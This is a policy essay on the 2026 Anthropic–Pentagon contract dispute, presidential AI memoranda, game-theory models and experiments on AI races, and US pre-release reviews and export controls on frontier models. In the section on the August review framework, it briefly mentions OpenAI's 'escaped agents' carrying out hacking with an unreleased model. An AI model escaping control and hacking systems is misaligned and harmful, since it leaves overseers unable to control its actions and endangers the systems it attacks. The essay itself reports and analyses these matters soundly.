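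Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the narrower reading of the statute. He argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while what Congress said at the time points to different threats. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it. In three major cases since 2018, the court had reversed earlier rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case and still rule against Anthropic.

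### Memorandum 11

While the lawsuits went on, Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into policy when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. The memorandum applies to intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces.

Trump ordered officials to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. An army can reasonably demand this, because a commander shouldn't have to worry that a supplier will switch off a system during an operation, whether over a political dispute, an unpaid bill or a change of owner.

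Lin found that Anthropic could not access a deployed model and that the Pentagon approved each new one, so Anthropic already met most of this demand. It is unclear what "prevent use of" covers. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain tasks, officials could argue that it has prevented the model's use. The memorandum doesn't specify whether that counts, so the contracts will probably have to.

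Officials must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, including work they do as subcontractors. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year, for purposes such as testing or sharing intelligence about threats, and must report them to two of the president's advisers. Such an exception would fit the NSA's work with Mythos fairly well. Ending a contract is a more proportionate response to a supplier whose terms the government dislikes than designating it a supply chain risk, though "pattern of conduct" is vague enough to worry companies.

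Trump's limits on surveillance are much weaker. He prohibited "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and the use of AI to censor speech or embed ideological bias, and he made commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting civil liberties. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds nothing to existing law, and Amodei was worried about surveillance that the law permits. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

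The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* distinguishes between who controls a system in use and what the system may lawfully do. Trump answered the first question clearly but left most of the second to existing law and to policies he told officials to rewrite. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned the law firm's clients that the updated directive could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

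Memorandum 11 replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, from October 2024. Biden had also wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, but a framework issued with his memorandum banned some uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from decisions critical to using nuclear weapons. For other uses with serious consequences, they generally had to assess the risks and test the system first.

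Trump rescinded that guidance too. This didn't make everything on Biden's list legal, because the Constitution and other laws still apply. But the sitting president or a successor can easily remove limits that exist only as presidential policy, so an "any lawful use" clause that relies on them can come to allow more without any change to the contract.

### What Congress could settle

A law would be a firmer limit than a company's terms or a president's memorandum, and Congress has considered such laws. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024, but the Senate did not. The bill would have stopped agencies from buying personal records from data brokers when they would otherwise need a court order to get them. A law like that would close much of the gap Amodei described, whichever company supplied the AI.

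In 2023, members of both parties introduced a bill to forbid using AI to launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. The bill addressed the most serious case but not the smaller autonomous weapons that Anthropic's restriction also covers.

After Trump signed Memorandum 11, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI leaves Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Hearings could at least establish what the contracts allow. But Congress has not always used its powers. When Hegseth sent the committees letters without the explanation the law required, the committees did not ask for more.

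### Authority, reliability and what the maker knows

The Pentagon's best argument is that an elected government should control the use of force. Hardly anyone in this dispute disagrees: Amodei accepts the principle, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. The principle gives the Pentagon good grounds to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but it is a much weaker reason to punish a company for offering them, since a citizen in a democracy can normally refuse to sell something to the government.

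Hegseth's claim that Anthropic wanted a "veto" is hard to reconcile with his statement to Amodei on 24 February that he had many other suppliers, because a company has little power over a customer that can replace it. But replacing Claude took months, and until then Anthropic's terms could matter a good deal.

The possible phone call for an exception is a better example for the Pentagon's case. Anthropic seems to have offered exceptions to make its limits more flexible, but a commander who needs a company's permission during an attack is no longer fully in command. A flat ban, agreed in advance, would keep the company out of individual operations. Anthropic's claim to have no role in them is more convincing if it never grants exceptions case by case.

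The argument about reliability in war applies to both sides, because a model can make an operation fail by wrongly refusing a task, as Katsas feared, or kill the wrong people by accepting a task it can't do well. An "any lawful use" clause protects the Pentagon only from refusals and doesn't make the model better at telling soldiers from civilians.

Anthropic may know better than the Pentagon where Claude tends to fail, but that knowledge might only oblige the company to warn the military, not entitle it to forbid particular uses. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, tells an air force how much strain a wing can take, and the air force decides whether to exceed that limit in an emergency.

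That comparison works if the customer heeds warnings and does its own testing. Hegseth's January strategy let a board waive many testing rules, which makes it less safe to rely on a warning alone. Amodei's limit on autonomous weapons is therefore easier to defend as a temporary measure. It should loosen as models improve or as independent tests show they can do the job.

Surveillance is different because better engineering wouldn't answer the objection. A perfectly accurate model would make mass surveillance more effective. If the only limit is that the use must be "lawful", government lawyers usually decide what that means, often in secret, and the people under surveillance may never learn enough to sue. A company's refusal is a poor substitute for a proper law, since the next supplier may agree, but until Congress acts, it is one of the few limits that officials can't remove by reinterpreting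 the law.

The designation makes both kinds of refusal rarer. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. Other AI companies can see what happened to Anthropic when it refused, and officials may hear fewer of the honest warnings the Pentagon needs about models that aren't ready.

### Where each side brought in foreign rivals

Rivalry with China and Russia had little to do with the public break. In their posts of 27 February, Trump and Hegseth wrote about American troops, the Constitution and the politics of Silicon Valley, and neither mentioned a foreign rival. In court, the government relied on the needs of a military at war with Iran.

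In Memorandum 11, Trump wrote that competitors had been deploying AI for military and intelligence purposes "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", and promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over any adversary.

Amodei makes almost the same contrast between democracies and their rivals as Trump, who takes it to show that Americans can trust their own military with the technology. But Amodei sees it as a reason to put some uses off limits even to Americans. In his January essay, he called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

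If the United States could lose the AI race by a matter of months, the Pentagon's decision to exclude one of the country's leading developers is hard to justify. Hegseth may have believed that OpenAI, Google and xAI could supply models just as good. If he didn't, he cared more about controlling the terms of use than about having all the best models.

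## What models and experiments say about racing and safety

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how the military may use a finished model. Many AI safety researchers believe that rivalry also affects how companies build models, because racing makes developers careless. To work out when that would happen, economists and political scientists have described the race as a simple game, and two researchers have had several hundred people play one.

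In most of these games, the danger arises when hostile rivals are in a close race and safety slows them down. The researchers disagree about whether rivals should know more about each other and whether safety research always helps.

### A race in which teams can cut corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out a simple model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

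Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival win.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be safe because it would lose everything in a disaster. But if it takes too many precautions, its rival can overtake it by taking fewer. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival has to cut its own safety to s − Δ to draw level.

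Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write out the payoffs, which make the leader's choice easy to derive. If the rival overtakes, it can expect s − Δ, the chance that its own AI works. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s from the leader's AI. It is indifferent when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s = Δ/e. Any more caution would tempt the rival to overtake, so the leader stops there. If its lead is at least as large as e, it can choose total safety.

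With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader picks a safety level of s = 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. The rival could win only by cutting its own safety level to 0.1, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.1, the same as if it let the leader win. With a lead of 0.4, the leader picks s = 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

| Lead | Disaster at e = 0.25 | Disaster at e = 0.5 | Disaster at e = 1 |
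|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Officials who want a longer American lead and people who want better relations with China can both cite this formula, because the risk falls as the lead grows and as enmity declines. But the two policies can interfere with each other. If Washington doubled its lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but frightened Beijing so much that enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would still be 80 per cent.

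The size of a lead also means little until we know how much time safety takes. In the model, a lead of 1 exactly offsets the ground a team loses by taking full precautions. If we treat scores as time, and full precautions would take an extra year, a six-month lead is 0.5, which is enough for total safety at e = 0.5. If they would take five years, the same lead is only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. So Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" an American lead could work very well or hardly at all, depending on how hard AI is to control.

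The model also assumes that the leader will use its lead to be safer. A leader who underestimates the risk would choose a safety level well below Δ/e.

Enmity here measures how much a team loses when a rival wins, and agreements can change it. Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the companies pledge half, and all value the causes that receive the money as much as their own profits, losing the race hurts a company only half as much. Enmity of 0.5 then falls to 0.25, and with a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 60 per cent. Getting two governments to share military power would be much harder than getting companies to share money.

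### Whether rivals should know how close they are

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information could make the race more dangerous. They assumed that chance gives each team a capability somewhere between 0 and µ. A low µ means that teams differ little in skill, so cutting corners can easily decide the race. With e = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
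|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands in the race can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, but it knows the cut would make its own AI more dangerous if it was going to win anyway. Two teams that know they are almost level can see that a small cut would decide the race, so each undercuts the other until little safety is left. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful without losing, but in this model the danger added by close races outweighs the safety gained in uneven ones.

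This result depends on the details of the model, so it is not enough to conclude that governments should avoid measuring the gap between American and Chinese AI systems. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, found the same two opposing effects in a model of states racing for a dangerous military technology. In their model, the race was usually less risky when states knew each other's capabilities than when each knew only its own. This matches the first row of the table but not the third.

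Armstrong's teams also choose only once, whereas real developers can watch each other and change course. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the technology advances, but disappears once both have stopped.

If each firm can immediately see the other stop, both stop before the danger grows too large relative to the profit. Past a certain point, each firm would rather stop if its rival has stopped, so one can stop first, knowing the other will see this and do the same. If detection is slow enough, a firm that stops could fall far behind before its rival notices, so both may race until disaster is certain.

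The outcome also depends on trust. When each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, the game always ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might stop at once or race for ever. Faster detection can even hurt at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines what happens when companies hide their newest models for a while before releasing them. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes restraint harder to maintain. This is a realistic worry, since American companies had stronger models in development when Kimi K3 appeared to close the gap.

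The papers' findings on transparency seem to differ partly because they cover different kinds of information. A firm can panic when it learns that a rival is close behind, but learning that a rival has slowed down gives it a reason to slow down too. A government that wants to make competition less dangerous should therefore care more about what its rival is doing now than about exactly who is ahead, though the same inspection would often reveal both.

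### Prisoner's dilemmas and coordination games

People who think restraint is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this into a formula. Each country's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. If alignment work slows capability, a country that does more of it loses security while its rival races on, so both countries cut alignment work to the minimum.

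That conclusion follows almost immediately from the formula, because security depends only on capability. A disaster that hurt both countries would not lower either one's score. Catalini and colleagues defend this by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment a more distant one. The model assumes this view, so it can't be evidence for it, though some leaders may well think that way.

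In a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, did include the shared danger. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets a smaller amount, B. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the extra risk. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

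(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, this gain is 24. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is below 24 and when it is above 24.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 15 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 69 | 54 |
| Both accelerate | 45 | 30 |
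| It holds back alone | 21 | 6 |

At a cost of 15, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, even though each country would get 60 if both held back and only 45 if both accelerated. At a cost of 30, each country does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and each country will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

The same reasoning appears less formally in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a writer who teaches philosophy. The post compares the gain from winning, W, with the loss from a disaster, D. If the other side has stopped, racing alone is a bad bet once the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). For someone who thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more.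 The threshold rises to 50 per cent for someone who thinks the gain and the loss would be equally large.

This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to China, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has stopped racing. But fear of losing makes trusting the rival much more frightening.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) also call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei said he would prefer that too. Those answers fit a coordination game better than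 a prisoner's dilemma, although it is easy to promise to pause if nobody expects every competitor to do so.

The RAND model may understate the case for holding back because it assumes that once either country accelerates, both suffer the full harm, even if the careful country wins the race. In that model, holding back alone therefore does nothing for safety. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, only the winner's precautions affect safety, so a careful leader makes everyone safer.

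### When safety research could increase the risk

Safety research normally makes any particular system less dangerous. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that it can increase the overall risk, because states may deploy a less mature technology sooner once they think it is safer. Hatz describes this as one of the new insights from combining ideas about nuclear rivalry with models of commercial races.

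Suppose a government will not deploy a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster but will accept a 10 per cent chance. If researchers cut the chance from 30 to 10 per cent, the government deploys the system, and the actual risk rises from zero to 10 per cent. If the government would have deployed the system anyway, the same research cuts the risk by two-thirds.

The paradox therefore applies only to governments that the danger would otherwise have stopped. Stafford and colleagues found that a state that is behind usually waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, unless the rivalry is intense and the state is fairly capable. Hegseth's policy of accepting "imperfect alignment" suggests he would not wait, in which case safety research should mostly help.

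In Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, safety progress makes restraint easier. Firms can develop at any speed up to a maximum, while a safety threshold rises at a constant fraction g of the maximum speed. Risk appears only when the most advanced firm goes above the threshold. A firm can wait for the threshold to catch up and then continue developing, and the wait is shorter when safety progresses faster.

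Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced, and safety advances at half the maximum speed, so profits would grow by 5 per cent if both kept to the threshold. In the simplest version of the model, where any breach of the threshold brings the same risk, both would be better off keeping to it if the risk of disaster exceeded roughly 5 per cent a year. Either might still break away, because a firm gains more by getting ahead alone than by speeding up along with its rival. Fudenberg and Koh found that only racing is stable when the risk is low enough, and only restraint is stable when it is high enough.

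### What people did in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. It analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each player took the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

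The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and the two shared the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 per cent chance of a setback.

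Before the experiment, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later.

The level of risk may have made so little difference partly because the rules gave people a strong incentive, at every level, to get slightly ahead. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the prize. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 per cent, that one choice carries only a 10 per cent risk. The player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe and share the prize.

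The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses the researchers had not planned. The clearest result was that people copied their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponents and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

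The effect of falling behind is also hard to separate from copying. Since only Unsafe choices move a player faster, a player is behind exactly when the opponent has chosen Unsafe more often. A player who then speeds up might fear losing or might be retaliating. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating these patterns as cause and effect.

The experiment gives some support to the idea that one competitor's risk-taking spreads to others. It didn't test how people respond when everyone shares the danger, because a setback hurt only the winner. The disaster that AI safety researchers fear would hurt the loser as well. That could make players more careful, or make them feel that caution is pointless if the other side is reckless.

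### Races between language models, and role-playing games

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same game with seven language models instead of people (*Humans Are More Diverse*). They also tried races with three to five players. The models behaved very differently from one another, and some that chose Unsafe equally often overall reacted differently to their opponents or to being behind. Adding players had no consistent effect.

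The researchers checked whether the models understood the game before interpreting their choices. Some models could repeat the rules accurately but lost track of the score or miscalculated what they stood to gain. Giving them correct arithmetic or relabelling the two choices could change what they did, even though the rules stayed the same.

These results therefore don't show whether AI systems are naturally cautious or reckless, but they do suggest that an army shouldn't trust a language model's strategic advice just because it sounds reasonable. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, includes a scenario in which a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit, so the minister's advice would have depended on which model he or she used. This is a single example with older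 models.

Role-playing exercises are less tidy but closer to real politics. In *Intelligence Rising*, people play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects lessons from 43 games, totalling nearly 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

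Players running companies often stressed safety when they spoke to governments but gave it low priority internally. Companies usually sided with their own governments. Spying was common, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. Good outcomes almost always required coordination. Players could agree to slow down, usually after governments stepped in, but they found it hard to trust each other and often cheated.

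The lessons from these games are interesting as a list of things that could go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how likely those things are. They come from the memories of the three people who ran the games. Those three designed the game partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules start the players off in something like a race. A player acting as president also has no voters to answer to and no army that might refuse an order.

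### From players to governments

The most obvious problem with applying any of these games to the United States and China is that nobody can measure the enmity between them. In Armstrong's model, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 1 can raise the chance of disaster from 20 per cent to 60 per cent. An 80 per cent figure from the formula therefore illustrates how the model's variables interact and is not a forecast.

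The US government decides how hostile to be towards China, but competing companies decide most of the safety precautions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

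Most of the models also have a finishing line and one winner. If AI is more like electricity, as Scharre thinks, the race would be much less decisive, since a country could come second and still benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are usually less dangerous when a small lead matters less. So if the sceptics are right about the technology, the race should be safer than Armstrong's formula implies, unless leaders wrongly believe that the winner will take everything.

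Leaders' beliefs may matter more than anything else in these models. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments judge the danger the same way. In practice, one might think it is in a prisoner's dilemma while the other sees a coordination game. Trump has said that winning would help deal with the risks. If he believes racing does little harm, even a very worried Chinese government could not expect him to hold back.

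### Testing the assumption that safety costs speed

Nearly every result so far depends on the assumption that safety slows developers down, which none of this work tests. Armstrong and colleagues build the assumption into the score, Catalini and colleagues state it as a condition, and the rules of the experiment make a player who chooses Safe move more slowly.

Suppose total safety slowed a team by only a quarter as much as Armstrong and colleagues assumed. A rival that is 0.1 behind would then have to give up 0.4 of safety to catch up, instead of 0.1. With e = 0.5, the leader could choose s = 0.8, so the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 20 per cent. This is exactly the same effect as making the lead four times longer. If safety did not slow teams at all, the leader would choose total safety however small its lead was.

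The averages change just as much. Making safety precautions slow teams down only a quarter as much has the same effect as raising µ from 0.5 to 2 in the earlier table. When both teams know everything, the average chance of disaster falls from 67 to 23 per cent.

Making safety measures less burdensome also has an advantage over extending a lead, because it does not require anyone to fall behind. The White House's proposed research into making models easier to understand and control could help, and would help more if Chinese developers could use the results. American officials might object to giving a rival better and more reliable AI.

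How much safety work actually holds a company back probably varies a great deal with the type of work. Customers want a model that follows instructions and doesn't invent facts, so work on reliability can pay for itself. Catalini and colleagues expect the ability to check what AI systems have done to become one of a company's main competitive advantages, but they also expect companies to do too little checking when a failure would mostly hurt other people. Precautions against a rare disaster that would hit everyone are the clearest case of work that holds a company back, because they take time and win few customers.

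Some delays also have little to do with safety. Much of the time needed to approve software for a military network may be paperwork, and cutting that would make the Pentagon faster without making its AI more dangerous. Skipping most of the Osprey's airflow tests also saved time, but it made the aircraft less safe. Decisions like that one are better evidence of what governments and companies give up for speed than any game in which the designer has already set how much safety is lost by going faster.

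## What government and company decisions show about racing and safety

In 2026 the Trump administration drafted, dropped and then revived a plan to examine frontier models before release, and Anthropic weakened a promise to stop training models that it could not make safe. People cited competitors in the arguments over both decisions, but those who oppose a rule for other reasons can easily give China as their reason.

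Rivalry is more likely to have caused a decision if its details fit the stated fear. An official who worries about Chinese spies, for example, should care more about what people in China can download than about what a company's Canadian engineers can use.

### How a 90-day review became a 30-day one

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. It worried officials enough that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the head of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. Officials responded by drafting an executive order asking developers to show the government their most advanced models before releasing them.

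Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days with each model. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had run AI policy at the White House until earlier that year, was among those who convinced Trump that this would help Chinese competitors. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), White House staff had thought Sacks supported the order.

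On 2 June Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days for the review. Little else seems to have changed. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the text was nearly identical to a draft leaked on 22 May. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) concludes that the core of the plan "survived intact". The argument about China probably shortened the review by two months but did not prevent it.

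Officials put the American lead in model ability at roughly six months. If every American release came 90 days later, the gap between the American and Chinese models on sale would halve. A 30-day delay would shrink it to about five months.

This overstates the loss. Developers could train their next model while officials examined the last one, so the delay would not grow with each generation. Chinese companies that learn from American models through distillation would have to wait longer too. The government would have access to each model during the review, so American agencies would not necessarily get it later.

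Sacks called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", so he would probably have opposed a long review even if China had no AI industry. Trump, however, gave America's lead over China as his reason for refusing the draft, and soon afterwards he signed a version with a shorter review. Rivalry with China therefore looks like a cause of the shorter review, although American companies that compete with one another would also have preferred a shorter wait.

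### What the June order covers

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, refers to "global AI dominance" and theft by adversaries but does not name China. Trump told the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners".

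News reports generally described this as a review before public release, but trusted partners may get a model well before the public does. Anthropic, for example, had given Mythos only to selected organisations such as banks and technology companies. A developer that releases its models in stages could therefore complete the government's review without delaying the public release.

The review was voluntary, and Trump wrote that nothing in that part of the order authorised compulsory licensing. The White House also said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The order's test is hacking ability, so a model that deceived its users but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside it.

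Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the review as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. The administration introduced the review because it feared AI-assisted attacks, though it shortened the process for fear of losing the lead. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year.

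Giving the job to the NSA also created a new worry. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

### The cut-off of Mythos and Fable

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further than a voluntary review. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos or Fable, its other leading model. The requirement included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on models, and on access to them, unprecedented.

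Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. They linked Washington's closer oversight of new models to concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse the models. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

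Americans lost access to two of their country's best models because officials feared what rivals might do with them. The simplest race argument predicts the opposite, because a government that cared only about speed would not have accepted that loss.

However, the restriction fits the stated fear poorly. Lutnick's letter treated citizens of allied countries like citizens of China and Russia, and it shut out some of the engineers who had built Mythos. This is partly because export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Officials who used that law in a hurry would get a broad ban even if they did not want one.

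Another possible explanation is that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which it was already fighting in court. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, found it incoherent to loosen chip controls on China and then use the first export controls on AI models "to blast an American company".

Officials soon treated OpenAI with similar caution, which makes it less likely that a grudge fully explains their actions. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The delay was only about 12 days. But officials had given Anthropic an order and made only a request of OpenAI, which had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased them. The quarrel may therefore have affected how harshly officials acted.

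The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps made the review voluntary in name only. The centre is a frequent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument. A company that knows the government can halt a release overnight has a strong reason to accept a review it could legally refuse. The centre also considers the resulting system more extensive than the two main requirements that President Biden placed on AI and cloud companies in 2023. If so, security fears led an administration that opposed regulation to control releases more tightly than its predecessor had.

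### An unpublished framework that leaves out open-weight models

On 4 August officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on how the voluntary review would work. They did not publish the terms, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the review covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but officials had not clearly defined either term. A company submits a nearly finished model, and officials from several agencies examine it for up to 30 days.

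The review had grown since June. Officials told executives it would check whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, break into classified systems, or penetrate the networks that control nuclear weapons.

Developers would reportedly have to keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, log who used it, and limit their own employees' access. These are sensible precautions against theft by foreign spies. They might also reduce the danger of losing control of a model, because companies often use new models internally before releasing them. An unreleased model was involved in the hacking by OpenAI's escaped agents. The rules could keep an untested model away from a company's own systems for the month of the review, but they would not apply in the months before it.

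The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which is its strangest feature. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is public, and users in China or Russia can remove its safeguards. If fear of rivals explained the whole policy, these models should have been among the first that officials wanted to see before release.

The exemption makes more sense for Chinese open-weight models. The US government can't make Moonshot or DeepSeek hand over a model before release, but American officials can test it freely once it is published, as they did with Kimi K3. The exemption also removes an obstacle to American open-weight developers catching up with their Chinese rivals. Some of these American developers still disliked it, because customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

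Officials have not publicly explained the exemption, so it is unclear whether competition with China caused it. Lobbying by developers and the difficulty of reviewing an open model in secret are also plausible reasons. One executive who attended the briefing told The New York Times that the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous.

Secrecy makes the framework harder to judge. The detailed hacking tests could show an attacker what to look for, so there is a reasonable security argument for hiding them. It is much harder to see how keeping the general rules secret protects anyone from China. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to take over the work so that people could see and question it.

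### The accord of 29 September

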